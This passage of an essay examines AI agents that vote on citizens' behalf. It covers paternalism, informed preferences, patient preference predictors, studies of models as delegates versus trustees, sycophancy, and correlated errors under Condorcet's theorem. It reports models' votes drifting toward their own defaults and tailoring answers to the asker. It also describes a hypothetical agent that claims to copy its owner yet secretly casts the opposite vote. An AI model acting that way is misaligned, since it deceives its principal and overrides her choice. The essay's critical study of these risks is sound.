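Ahlstrom-Vij's other defense doesn't depend on what Ana really wants. He says people object to paternalism most strongly when a choice affects only the person making it, such as whether to wear a seat belt. A vote helps decide the laws everyone lives under, so correcting it is not an attempt to make the voter better off, and he thinks it requires less evidence than interfering in someone's private life would. For the same reason, he wouldn't use a model to choose people's careers or spouses.

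If paternalism has to be for the person's own good, he has a point. A corrected vote on the tariff would help Ana's town, but Ana might lose her job as a result. Still, this defense doesn't fit well with the argument from regret, in which the correction is meant to serve the voter. In this defense it is meant to protect everyone else from the voter, and sometimes a correction can't do both.

Suppose a housing bill would let a landlord charge his tenants more, but he opposes it because he thinks it would cost him money. If he cares only about his income, his informed vote is yes, so correcting his mistake would help him and hurt his tenants. An agent meant to protect other people should therefore leave the mistake uncorrected. Such cases may be fairly uncommon, since Brennan cites evidence that most people vote for what they believe is good for the country. But they show that protecting others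 and serving the voter can conflict, and a designer may have to choose between them.

Correcting a single vote also protects hardly anyone. Brennan himself explains voters' ignorance by the fact that one vote almost never decides an election, so people have little reason to study. By the same reasoning, the need to protect the town can't justify Ana's agent overriding her, though it might justify a system that corrects millions of votes.

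But if the aim is to protect other people, Ana can object that she has lost her equal say, rather than that the agent treats her like a child. Ahlstrom-Vij would answer that modelled democracy isn't a form of epistocracy, because everyone could still take part and the result would follow people's own real preferences. People can take part without having an equal say, though. As we saw, correcting mistakes takes the most control from the people who know least, and in Althaus's estimates the views of poor and rural people were among those that moved most.

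The philosopher David Estlund thinks arguments for giving power to the knowledgeable often rest on the "expert/boss fallacy", which Econlib (2011), in a note on Brennan's work, explains as the mistake of thinking that expertise is enough to give one person power over others. Brennan agrees that it isn't enough. He argues instead from a right not to be subject to high-stakes decisions made by incompetent people, and compares voting to plumbing and hairdressing, which governments often restrict to people with licenses. But a licensing board only stops an unqualified plumber from working, while an agent that changes Ana's vote does something like sending somebody else to do the job in the plumber's name.

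### Who does well on the quiz?

Estlund also raised the demographic objection against John Stuart Mill's plan to give educated people extra votes. Educated people may be disproportionately rich or white, and they may share biases that do more harm than their education does good. A government could adjust for race and wealth, but biases nobody has noticed might remain. Estlund doesn't claim to know that such biases exist. He thinks a political system is legitimate only if it isn't open to reasonable objections, and that this objection is reasonable.

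Brennan believes the simulated oracle avoids the objection, because the simulated public has the same mix of ages, incomes and races as the real one. Ahlstrom-Vij tells critics that researchers can add any factor they name, and that ordinary elections have unknown biases too. Low turnout, unfair district boundaries and technical faults can all distort the popular will.

In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, Ingham and Wiens show that this leaves out factors critics can name, which are probably important but which election surveys measure badly or not at all. To find these factors, they ask why some people get perfect scores when others with the same recorded details don't. Perhaps the people with perfect scores are more ambitious or conscientious, or enjoy collecting facts that support their own side. Any of these traits might also affect how they vote, regardless of what they know.

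They compare this with statins, drugs that reduce the risk of heart disease. People who take statins can still have a higher average risk than people who don't, because those at high risk are the ones who take them. Comparing the two groups could make a useful drug look harmful.

To see how large the error could be, suppose 1,000 factory workers have identical recorded details, but half of them follow politics enthusiastically, which the survey doesn't ask about. Suppose also that knowledge doesn't affect anyone's opinion of the tariff, so among both the enthusiasts and the rest, people who pass the quiz support it at the same rate as people who fail.

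| Workers | Number | Pass the quiz | Support the tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 500 | 400 | 30% |
| Others | 500 | 100 | 70% |

Half of the workers support the tariff, but only 190 of the 500 who pass the quiz do (38%), because most of those who pass are enthusiasts. A model that compares people by their quiz scores would predict that informing everyone would lower support from 50% to 38%, even though support wouldn't change.

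Ingham and Wiens write about whether informed people vote for the best option, but informed preferences raise the same problem. They claim only that we have no good reason to expect better decisions from epistocracy than from democracy, not that its decisions would be worse. That is enough to weaken Ahlstrom-Vij's reply. Ordinary elections are also imperfect, but they count the votes people cast, and someone who wants to replace those votes with estimates should have to show that the estimates are good.

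A personal agent can avoid this problem. If Ana said she cares about wages, and the agent votes no because the tariff would lower them, it hasn't compared her with anyone else. It could still be wrong about her reasons or about the tariff.

### A rational agent inside every voter

Many economists use an idea like the informed voter when people make inconsistent choices. They try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen without limits on attention, information, intelligence or self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this assumes there is a perfectly rational agent inside each person, and that all mistakes come from the psychology around it. They see no psychological evidence for this agent, and no reason to think that good reasoning would always lead it to a definite preference.

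In one experiment, some students received a coffee mug and said how much money they would accept for it, and their median answer was $7.12. Others chose between receiving a mug and receiving money, and valued the mug at only $3.12. Both groups could go home with the same things, so the difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from it which price is the mistake.

They also imagine Joe, who picks cream cake or fruit depending on which one the cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe except that he knows everything, makes no errors and has perfect self-control. He knows how much pleasure the cake would give him and how the fruit would affect his health, but there may be no correct way to weigh one against the other. If there isn't, he makes no mistake by taking whichever is displayed more prominently, and Joe has no hidden preference for the cafeteria to discover.

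Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Energy companies often sell the same electricity at different prices, and customers who pick a more expensive plan because the prices are confusing would surely rather pay less. Ana's case is similar because the tariff works against her own aim.

Tom, the voter with six thoughts in favor of rent control and four against, is more like Joe. An agent could learn everything about rents and still find that Tom's answer depends on which thoughts come to mind. If it said that an informed Tom would support rent control, it might be inventing that preference for him.

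The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends correcting people's preferences to measure their welfare. *On the Econ within* (2016), a reply to him, acknowledges that he doesn't fully endorse the approach it criticizes. But Hausman is wary of steering people's choices. He and Welch argue that rational persuasion leaves people in control of their decisions, while exploiting flaws in their thinking does not. So someone can believe that Ana has an informed preference and that an agent can discover it, yet still think the agent should try to persuade her instead of voting on her behalf.

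### Patients who can't be asked

Medicine has a well-established practice of deciding as another person would. When patients are unconscious or otherwise can't make their own decisions, a relative or other surrogate often decides for them. Under the substituted judgment standard, surrogates try to choose what the patient would choose if able. The usual justification is that this respects the values the patient had when last able to decide. But surrogates often guess wrong, and many find the responsibility very stressful.

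Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor that would estimate a patient's wishes from surveys of demographically similar people. The proposal resembles modelled democracy and met a similar objection. Critics said that even an accurate prediction would fail to respect patients if it was based on other people's answers rather than the patient's own values and reasons.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tried to answer this objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They proposed training a language model on material from the individual patient, such as earlier treatment decisions. The proposal drew fifteen responses in the *American Journal of Bioethics* alone. The team returned to the idea in *Let's Build It and Find Out!* (2025) and answered its critics at length in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising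 Patient Preference Prediction* (2026).

Critics worried about privacy, damage to family relationships, and whether the predictions would be reliable. Two of them, Starke and Jox, warned that language models can give contradictory answers and are sensitive to small changes in wording. They then helped develop a similar predictor using somewhat different methods. It was right up to 70.6% of the time on average, making it about as accurate as human surrogates are typically estimated to be, or more so. Earp and colleagues agree that only experiments can show how well the personalized version would work.

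A model might help to decide whether a patient gets life-saving treatment because the patient can't answer questions and someone has to make the decision anyway. Supporters of voting agents might conclude that a model can also vote on a tariff, since less is at stake, but Ana is competent and her agent can ask her. If she doesn't want the agent's help, she can vote for herself.

The difference also affects how well anyone can check the predictions. Earp and colleagues explain that a patient who dies can never confirm that the surrogate chose correctly. Even one who recovers may have been changed by the illness, and may answer differently than they would have before. But Ana's agent could give her the facts about wages and see whether she changes her mind.

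Ana is more like a patient who is awake. If a patient refuses an operation because she misunderstands the risks, her doctor should explain them. If she still refuses, the doctor generally has to accept her decision, even if it seems foolish. The doctor can't operate on the grounds that she would have agreed if she were better informed.

Substituted judgment is more useful for bills that Ana has never considered. If she has no view on groundwater permits and her agent can't reach her before the vote, voting according to her known values wouldn't be paternalistic, because it wouldn't override any choice she had made. It could still be presumptuous if she never asked the agent to vote on such things.

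In a response to Earp and colleagues, Ballantyne and Style propose that a predictor could draft a person's advance directive, the document that records their wishes about future treatment. The person could then correct and approve the draft while they still can. A voting agent could get permission early in a similar way, by showing its owner how it expects to vote on various kinds of bills and letting them change its answers before any of those bills come up.

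### Asked for, announced or hidden

Suppose Ana tells her agent, "I don't have time to study these bills, so vote the way I would if I had." If the agent then votes against a tariff bill, it isn't being paternalistic, because it is following her instructions. It doesn't need to claim that her informed preference is her real one, because she agreed to the arrangement. *Normative Economics and Paternalism* looks for a similar basis for public policy. Drawing on Rawls and Gerald Dworkin, it suggests that a liberal justification of paternalism depends on people's ability to consent voluntarily to a collective rule with paternalistic tendencies.

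Ana asked the agent only to correct her facts, so it would need separate permission to predict how her values might change. It should also tell her whose forecasts it uses, since she may not trust them. If she sees that it plans to vote no, reads its reasons and still wants to vote yes, it should vote yes, because she gave the general instruction and can make exceptions to it. Some people might want to rule out exceptions in advance, for instance because frightening campaign ads make them panic. An agent could accept that arrangement if they clearly asked for it.

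Now suppose Ana never asked for informed votes, but the company's terms of service say that its agents cast them. She accepted the terms without reading them. People often keep default settings, so her silence is weak evidence of what she wants. Burke was also open about his intentions, but he gave his speech after Bristol had elected him.

In this case, the agent should tell Ana before it votes against a view she has expressed, explain why, and give her time to stop it. If she doesn't reply, it should vote the way she said she wanted to. A sentence in the terms of service doesn't justify voting the other way. On bills where she has expressed no view, an announced policy of voting as she would if informed is much easier to defend, provided she can turn it off.

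A country that adopted modelled democracy would also announce its policy openly, and a majority might well have voted for it. But citizens who disagreed couldn't opt out by changing a setting, as Ana could. They couldn't easily repeal it either, because the model would also count the votes in any election on repeal.

The worst case is an agent that tells Ana it copies her views and then votes no on the tariff. This is wrong even if the agent is right about the wages and about how Ana would vote if informed. She believes she has voted yes, so she has no reason to correct the agent or to go and vote herself. The company might answer the charge of paternalism by saying that votes affect other people, but secretly changing a citizen's vote for the good of others looks a lot like election fraud. Even if Ana found out and was glad about the wages, she would still have good reason to delete the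 agent.

A company could also do this without meaning to. If the language model behind Ana's agent is biased against tariffs, the agent may vote no while the people who built it believe it copies her.

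## What happens when a language model judges what is best for a voter?

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Suyash Fulay and colleagues at MIT measured how much a language model's own leanings might affect the votes it casts for people. They had models vote on behalf of invented citizens, both by predicting what each citizen would choose and by judging what would be best for them. When the models judged what was best, more of their votes matched expert opinion on questions where experts largely agree. But on questions that depend more on values, more of their votes matched the model's default position.

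The trustee in this experiment follows the best-interests standard. Nobody asked the models what the citizens would choose if they knew more, so we can't tell from the results how well an agent could follow informed preferences. Other researchers have come closer to testing that, and so far the models have done badly.

### A hundred invented voters

Fulay and colleagues had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 Americans (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents). One biography is of Carlos Ramirez, a 29-year-old manager at a technology firm in San Diego who plays in a local soccer league and cares about immigration reform.

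The researchers then picked fifteen policies. Ten were contested, such as a higher minimum wage, stricter abortion laws and more immigration. The other five were on topics where the researchers judged that experts mostly agree: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, tariffs, fluoride in drinking water and school vaccination. They also wrote an opposite version of each policy to detect any model that answered yes to everything.

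The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and two smaller models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku. They found each model's default by asking whether it would support the policy and whether the policy would benefit society as a whole. As a delegate, the model read a person's biography and predicted their vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how well the person would do if the policy passed and if it failed, and a formula turned the scores into a vote. The researchers used five wordings of the delegate question and six of the trustee question because small changes in wording can change a model's answer.

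### Now or later?

A policy can help someone this year and hurt them in twenty, so a trustee has to decide how much the future counts. The researchers tried two formulas. In the first, the model scores six five-year periods, and the person's total is

$$U(\alpha)=\sum_{t=0}^{5}\alpha^{t}\,u_t$$

where $u_0$ is the score for the first five years and $u_5$ the score for the last five. The trustee works out one total for yes and one for no and votes for the higher. When $\alpha$ is 1, all six periods count equally, and when it is lower, later periods count for less.

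Suppose an agent expects a rent cap to leave Tom 20 points better off for the first five years, because his rent stays low, and 5 points worse off in each of the five periods after that, because landlords build less. With an $\alpha$ of 1, the later losses add up to 25 and the agent votes no. With an $\alpha$ of 0.9, they add up to about 18 and it votes yes.

The second formula needs only a short-term score and a long-term one:

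$$U(\alpha)=\alpha\,u_{\text{short}}+(1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{long}}$$

Here a high $\alpha$ favors the short term, the reverse of the first formula. If Tom's short-term scores are 70 for yes and 50 for no, and his long-term scores are 40 and 65, the totals are

$$U_{\text{yes}}=70\alpha+40(1-\alpha)=40+30\alpha$$
$$U_{\text{no}}=50\alpha+65(1-\alpha)=65-15\alpha$$

They are equal when $\alpha$ is 25/45, or about 0.56. The agent votes yes if $\alpha$ is higher and no if it is lower. Tom and the rent cap are the same either way, so whoever sets the weight decides his vote.

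The two formulas also differ at their "long-term" ends, where the first still gives the next five years a sixth of the weight and the second can ignore the short term completely. The paper's main results average the two formulas and label the long-term end $\alpha = 1$, so the researchers presumably reversed the weight in the second formula before averaging.

### Closer to the experts and closer to the default

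On the contested policies, every model's votes agreed with its own default more often when it acted as a long-term trustee:

| Contested policies | Delegate votes matching the default | Long-term trustee votes matching the default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican profiles, all models | 19% | 62% |
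| Independent profiles, all models | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic profiles, all models | 92% | 86% |

The defaults were mostly liberal, so Republicans' votes had the furthest to move, and they account for all of the overall rise. Agreement also rose more for people earning under $50,000 (from 54% to 76%) than for those earning over $100,000 (from 73% to 78%).

The change could be large. The models cast 59% of their votes for more immigration when acting as delegates and 92% when acting as long-term trustees. With the wording reversed, votes against limiting immigration rose from about 70% to 88%, a smaller shift in the same direction.

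On the five policies with expert consensus, trustee votes mostly moved toward the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions went from 75% to nearly 100%, and among Republican profiles, agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%.

GPT-4o mini was the main exception. As a delegate, it cast 64% of its votes against higher tariffs, as most economists would, but as a trustee it cast only 3% against them. Yet when asked whether tariffs should stay low, it voted yes for everyone. Its votes implied that nearly all of these people would gain from higher tariffs and that all of them would gain from low ones. It contradicted itself in much the same way on genetically modified food. Fulay and colleagues suspect that the model wasn't capable enough to give reliable scores.

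The problem also affects its results on contested policies. If we average the published figures separately for each wording, GPT-4o mini's agreement with its default rises from 63% to 94% under the first wording and falls from about 60% to 51% under the reversed one. This looks more like a tendency to find benefits in any proposal than a political lean. Claude Sonnet's agreement rises under both wordings, from about 58% to 74% and from 57% to 70%, so its shift is harder to explain this way.

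### A political lean or a different question?

Fulay and colleagues interpret the shift on contested policies as bias toward the models' default positions. But some of the shift may come from asking about a person's welfare rather than their vote.

One of the invented voters, Margaret Thompson, is a Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. As a delegate, GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As a trustee, it scored the pension at 85 for the short term and 90 for the long term, compared with 50 and 40 without it. A sick woman with dependents would probably be better off with a pension, and a conservative model might well give the pension the higher score too. Several of the contested policies offer people something valuable, such as housing or healthcare, and the models didn't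 have to work out who would pay when they answered as trustees.

Margaret's belief in self-reliance played no part in her scores. But when Claude scored universal healthcare for Maria, a Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents, it mentioned that a no vote would fit her values. Over the two time horizons, it scored yes at 55 and 70 and no at 75 and 50, so the options tie when the horizons have equal weight, and her vote depends on which horizon has more. The researchers left the definition of a good life to each model, and the models didn't always use the same criteria.

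Agreement fell among the Democratic profiles, whereas it would have risen toward 100% in every group if the trustees had just voted their defaults. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank from 73 points to 24. That is roughly what we would expect if the models gave party less weight when judging welfare.

GPT-4o judged that more immigration would benefit 98% of the voter profiles, although they have very different jobs and incomes. Few policies with winners and losers could benefit so many of them, so a reader could reasonably doubt that the voters' interests fully explain the result. A follow-up study could train a model to lean right and have it score the same hundred profiles. If its trustee votes also moved right, GPT-4o's default political leaning would be the likely cause of the original result.

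The movement toward expert opinion is just as hard to interpret, because the models' defaults already matched the experts on these five policies, with one exception (Claude voted against both allowing and banning genetically modified food). A trustee would therefore have voted almost identically whether it weighed the evidence or fell back on its default. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to test policies on which the experts and the default disagree.

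The voters were also invented, so nobody can check the delegate votes. Real Republicans may agree with these models on more than 19% of contested questions. Language models tend to make people with the same background too alike. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), two simulated Koreans of the same sex, age, education and region picked the same pair of policy options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people. If the delegates in the MIT experiment exaggerated partisanship, the jump to 62% is exaggerated too.

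All four models date from 2024, and the two larger ones showed bigger differences between delegate and trustee votes on the contested policies. Newer models might show even bigger differences, or they might be better at judging welfare. The experiment cost about $500, so it would be easy to repeat with newer models.

Even a perfect rerun wouldn't test informed preferences, because these can differ from best interests, as they do for Ana on the tariff. The researchers could add a third condition in which the model predicts how each person would vote with the same values and accurate facts. But the people are invented, so they can't learn the facts and tell us whether the model was right.

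### How newer models lean

More recent studies suggest that a model's default political position depends a good deal on how researchers measure it. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss parliamentary candidates also answer. All of them fell in a narrow area left of the parliament's center. Barmettler then gave flagship models the official summaries of 48 real referendums. Most of these models agreed most often with parties in the center or center-right, and a model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict how it voted on the referendums.

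A voting agent deals with actual bills, so the referendums are probably the better guide. They also revealed a bias toward voting no. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and a Mistral model on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. If a citizen had stated no view, an agent built on either model might vote against change without the citizen noticing.

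Some of the models' votes also depended on language. The Mistral model gave the same answer in all four of Switzerland's national languages only half the time, while GPT-5.4 did so 98% of the time. GPT-5.4 also matched the real outcome of almost every referendum. But the prompts included the date of each vote, so it may have remembered some results instead of judging the proposals.

On some issues, a model's positions can depend heavily on which company made it. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models on 107 propositions from Sweden's 2026 election. Four had closely related profiles, but Grok differed sharply on immigration, crime and gender. On a third legal gender, Grok scored −0.46, while the other five averaged +0.83. On repealing the country's gender recognition law, it scored +1.92, close to the +2 of the two parties most in favor, while the others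 averaged +0.79.

Language models also have default positions on foreign policy. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) had nine models respond to 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries. Most models supported posts from Ukrainian politicians and opposed posts from Russia's ruling party. The researchers asked about each post in seven ways and discarded cases where the answers conflicted, to avoid mistaking an effect of wording for a position.

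### Telling people what they want to hear

All these measurements assume that a model has a position of its own when it has no voter to represent. But models tend to agree with whoever is asking, which is called sycophancy. Companies train them partly on ratings from people, who tend to prefer answers they agree with. A model's default position may therefore depend partly on what it infers about the person asking.

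In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested whether models' political answers change with who is asking. They gave six models 500 survey questions on which American Democrats and Republicans differ, varied one sentence about the asker, and compared the models' answers with each party's. With no information about the asker, the models were closer to Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. This fell to between 14% and 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to between 85% and 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

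The models may have moved less to the left because they had less room to move that way. But Törnberg and Schimmel also asked them which answer the unidentified asker wanted to hear, and 75% of the time the models picked the one Democrats prefer. Most described this asker as a researcher or pollster. The left lean is real in that it appears whenever someone asks in the usual way, but some of it seems to come from tailoring answers to an assumed academic.

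Fulay and colleagues connect sycophancy to the choice between delegates and trustees. A sycophantic chatbot gives people agreement now and neglects their longer-term interest in the truth, much as a careless delegate might repeat a preference that will hurt the person who holds it. The comparison is limited because a delegate is supposed to agree with Ana about her own vote, and this becomes a problem only when the agent agrees with views she never expressed.

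An agent that knows Ana's party but not her opinion of a bill might do just that. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models news items about 450 policy questions, sometimes adding a description of the user's political type, the user's opinion, or both. Some models moved more in response to the opinion and others to the description, and how far a model followed one didn't reliably predict how far it followed the other. When given both, the models usually moved less than the sum of the two separate effects.

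So a builder can't check an agent for stereotyping by confirming that it follows clear instructions. One test is to keep Ana's stated reasons the same, change her party from Republican to Democrat, and see whether the agent votes differently for her. If her reasons settle how she would vote on a bill and the agent's vote still changes, it is relying on party stereotypes.

### Can models predict what people think after learning more?

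To test whether an agent can identify an informed preference, researchers need data from people who actually learned more. Two studies from September 2026 use such data from deliberative polls.

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, created personas that matched the 526 participants in the America in One Room weekend in Dallas on 13 details such as age, party and income. Five models answered the survey as these personas, first without the briefing materials and then with them. The models did worst on five questions about people in the opposing party. The real participants became slightly less hostile, by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile, by 0.50 points. The Claude, Gemini and Llama personas became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the participants did, and DeepSeek's personas barely changed.

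GPT-5.1 did better on policy questions, which matter more for voting, but it still moved in the opposite direction from the participants on 12 of 47. An agent that gets the direction wrong a quarter of the time would often do more harm than one that did not change people's votes.

The researchers also replaced the briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. With these articles, the GPT-5.1 and Gemini personas became less hostile to the other party by 0.75 points, more than three times the change in the people who had spent a weekend deliberating. This suggests that the information in the briefings may have little to do with a simulated change of mind.

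Jang and colleagues used a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll about whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. They created 498 agents from the records of real respondents, including each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. Among the real participants who chose a side, support for finishing the reactors rose from 57.0% to 59.3% after they studied the issue, and was 59.2% after three days of discussion. Among the agents, initial support ranged from 29% to 89% across the six language models tested. After the agents read the arguments and debated, the majority favored stopping construction with all six models.

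The models correctly reported how the real poll had ended when the researchers asked them directly, so ignorance of the result wasn't the problem. Discussion among the agents didn't explain much either, since agents that talked only to themselves reached similar positions. Agents were also far more likely to switch sides when the researchers presented an argument as the agent's own earlier writing, and 81% to 93% of them switched in that case. A voting agent that rereads its own notes could adopt a view in the same way and attribute it to its owner.

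Both studies have limits as tests of a personal agent. The models received short texts, while the people heard experts and talked with other citizens for days. The Korean committee didn't release individual records from the later surveys, so Jang and colleagues could compare only group totals. Most importantly, the agents had a handful of personal details and no interview, so they had no more information about people's reasons than the earlier survey models did. These results are strong evidence against predicting informed votes from demographic profiles, but an agent that had talked with its owner might do better.

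### A test with real voters

A better test would start with real people and bills they haven't studied. Each person would tell an agent how they would vote and why. The agent would then record its predictions of how that person would vote today and how they would vote after learning the relevant facts, along with the facts it expected to matter.

Researchers would next divide the people at random into three groups. One would read balanced factual briefings, another would read them and deliberate, and the third would do neither. Everyone would then vote again. The third group would show how often people change their answers for no particular reason. The researchers would also ask people about their values before and after, to separate informed preferences from reflective ones.

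The same language model shouldn't both write the briefing and make the prediction, because it could make its prediction come true by talking people into its own view. Models can influence people's opinions. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six models, and most discussed one of twelve policy topics, which covered 65 proposals in all. On average, the policy conversations moved opinions in directions that correlated with the changes in earlier deliberative polls. That is encouraging for agents that inform their owners, but unlike the polls, the conversations didn't bring Democrats and Republicans closer together.

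The overall share of correct predictions would be a poor measure of success because it can hide how often an agent changes votes wrongly. Suppose 1,000 people vote before and after learning about a bill, and 100 change sides. An agent that predicts no changes gets 900 informed votes right. Another agent predicts 120 changes, of which only 60 happen. It also gets 900 right, because it misses 40 people who changed sides and wrongly switches 60 who didn't.

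The direction of the mistakes also matters. If those 60 wrong changes split evenly between yes and no, the agent is unreliable but has little effect on the total. If 55 of them go toward the model's default, the agent is mostly presenting the model's opinion as its owners'. The researchers could check this by repeating the test with models that have different defaults.

No published study appears to have done all this with agents that interviewed their owners. Until one does, a company that claims its agents cast informed votes is asking citizens to trust an unproven prediction.

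### Who controls the default?

The more an agent relies on the language model's judgment, the more influence the model's maker has over the vote. The maker has little influence when an agent copies a clear instruction, but more when it estimates Ana's welfare, because the estimate depends on the model's judgment of which effects of a bill matter, how likely they are and how good or bad each would be for her. Fulay and colleagues warn that a wide shift toward trustees could concentrate decision-making power in the companies that make the models.

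A company could influence votes without taking any interest in the bills. Suppose its agents represent a million people, and 400,000 of them have never said anything relevant to a certain bill. If the agents use the model's default answer for those people, an update meant only to make the model more concise could change that default from yes to no, which would move all 400,000 votes and change the margin by 800,000.

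Companies make some of these choices deliberately. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes several ways companies shape political answers, including written rules for training, hidden instructions that accompany each conversation, and filters that block or change a reply. Companies disclose only part of this, so an outsider usually can't tell which step produced an answer.

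Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed their politics through small talk before asking a question. On abortion, OpenAI's system adapted its position to every kind of user, while Google's Gemma refused to take a position with any of them. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else. Declining to answer may be sensible for a chatbot, but for a voting agent it could mean abstaining. If the agent abstained more often for some kinds of citizens than for others, it would deprive the first group of votes.

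Citizens could switch to another company's agent, as Hidalgo hoped they would. Switching would help someone who objects to Grok's position on immigration, because several other models take a different one. It would help less against a lean that most models share. Barmettler found that, on the Swiss questionnaire, leading models from different families agreed with one another more than politicians from the same party did.

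Switching also depends on noticing a change. Grok 3 adapted its answers on abortion to both liberal and conservative users, but Grok 4.3 adapted them only to conservatives. The average position stayed about the same, so a test that measured only the average would have missed the change.

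## What changes when a whole electorate votes through such agents?

If Ana's agent gets her vote on the tariff wrong, the national result almost certainly won't change, but it may well change if a million agents running on one model make the same mistake.

Suppose 550,000 of a million citizens favor a bill, and their agents cast 5% of the votes incorrectly. If the mistakes are random, the agents vote no for 27,500 supporters and yes for 22,500 opponents, so the bill still passes with 545,000 votes. If all 50,000 mistakes change a yes to a no, support falls to 500,000 and the vote is tied.

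### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument for trusting large numbers of voters in 1785. A group chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability $p$ of being right, $p$ is above one half, and one voter's being right makes no difference to the chance that another is. For an odd number of voters $n$, the majority is then right with probability

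$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

which rises toward 1 as $n$ grows. If 1,001 voters are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose all 1,001 citizens hand their votes to agents that share one model, which is right on 80% of questions. Each citizen's vote becomes much more accurate. But the agents all make the same mistakes, so the majority is right only 80% of the time.

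Agents might rely on the model for only some of their votes. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) studies a similar case, in which each voter follows an opinion leader with some probability. If agents follow the shared model with some probability and otherwise copy an owner who is right 55% of the time, the results for 1,001 voters are:

| Chance that an agent follows the model | How often the majority is right |
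|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 98% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 100% | 80% |

Once a fifth of the votes come from the model, the majority is right no more often than if every vote did. When the model is wrong, its votes all go the same way, and the other voters' choices are too close to random to outweigh them.

Human voters aren't independent either, so 99.9% overstates how reliable the electorate is without agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that even people who vote in secret and never talk to each other share evidence and ways of thinking, which can mislead many of them at once. It rejects as untenable the idea that huge electorates are infallible. Random mistakes shrink a majority but rarely overturn it, yet Althaus estimated that better information would have changed the leading side on nearly half the questions about how government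 should work, which suggests that many voters' mistakes were shared.

The theorem also assumes that one option is correct. Whether a tariff would raise wages has a correct answer, but whether a town should accept lower pay to keep its factory may not.

### Would a choice of models help?

Even if citizens use agents from different companies, those companies' models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Better models would therefore make fewer mistakes, but would probably share more of the remaining ones.

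Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence implied, contradicted or had no bearing on another. The majority was right 72% of the time. It would have been right about 94% of the time if models with the same individual accuracy had made independent mistakes. Kohli measures the loss with the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

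where $k$ is the number of models and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.39, nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models like these could never raise the figure above about 2.6. Human annotators scored 5.8 on the same measure, presumably in groups of the same size, so they shared mistakes too, but fewer of them.

An agent that casts informed votes has to forecast what bills will do, and forecasts seem to have the same problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this overlap may not reflect real dependence. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models can fail on the same questions just because those questions are hard, so the result depends on how a researcher defines independence.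 But Kohli adjusted for difficulty, and it explained only about 7% of the shortfall in the main test.

Shared errors also make a landslide less convincing. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time would have at least two on each side in about 61% of cases. So if a million agents nearly all agree on a hard factual question, they may just have the same source. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent models would almost never have been wrong. Requiring more than a bare majority might help in some cases. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which uses votes from 28 models, finds that shared errors can change which threshold works best.

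### Which standards make mistakes more alike?

Agents that copied their owners perfectly would not change Condorcet's reasoning, because their votes would be as independent as their owners'. Imperfect agents mostly go wrong by misunderstanding their owners, and different agents will make different mistakes. The main exception is when owners have said nothing about a bill and the agents all fall back on the same default.

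Informed voting makes agents' mistakes more alike because every agent must answer the same factual questions. If 300,000 people care mainly about wages and the model is wrong about how a tariff affects them, it could cast all their votes for the wrong side. The error wouldn't change the vote of Ana's colleague who wants to protect domestic steel, so differences in values still limit the effect somewhat. Mistakes would also vary more if agents used forecasts from sources their owners trusted, though some of those sources would be less accurate.

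The best-interests standard removes much of the protection that values offer, because one model also judges what makes each person's life go well. In the experiment with invented voters, votes cast this way moved toward the model's default. Reflective preferences have a similar weakness, because a single model would predict how everyone's values would change.

### Swiss budgets and fair voting rules

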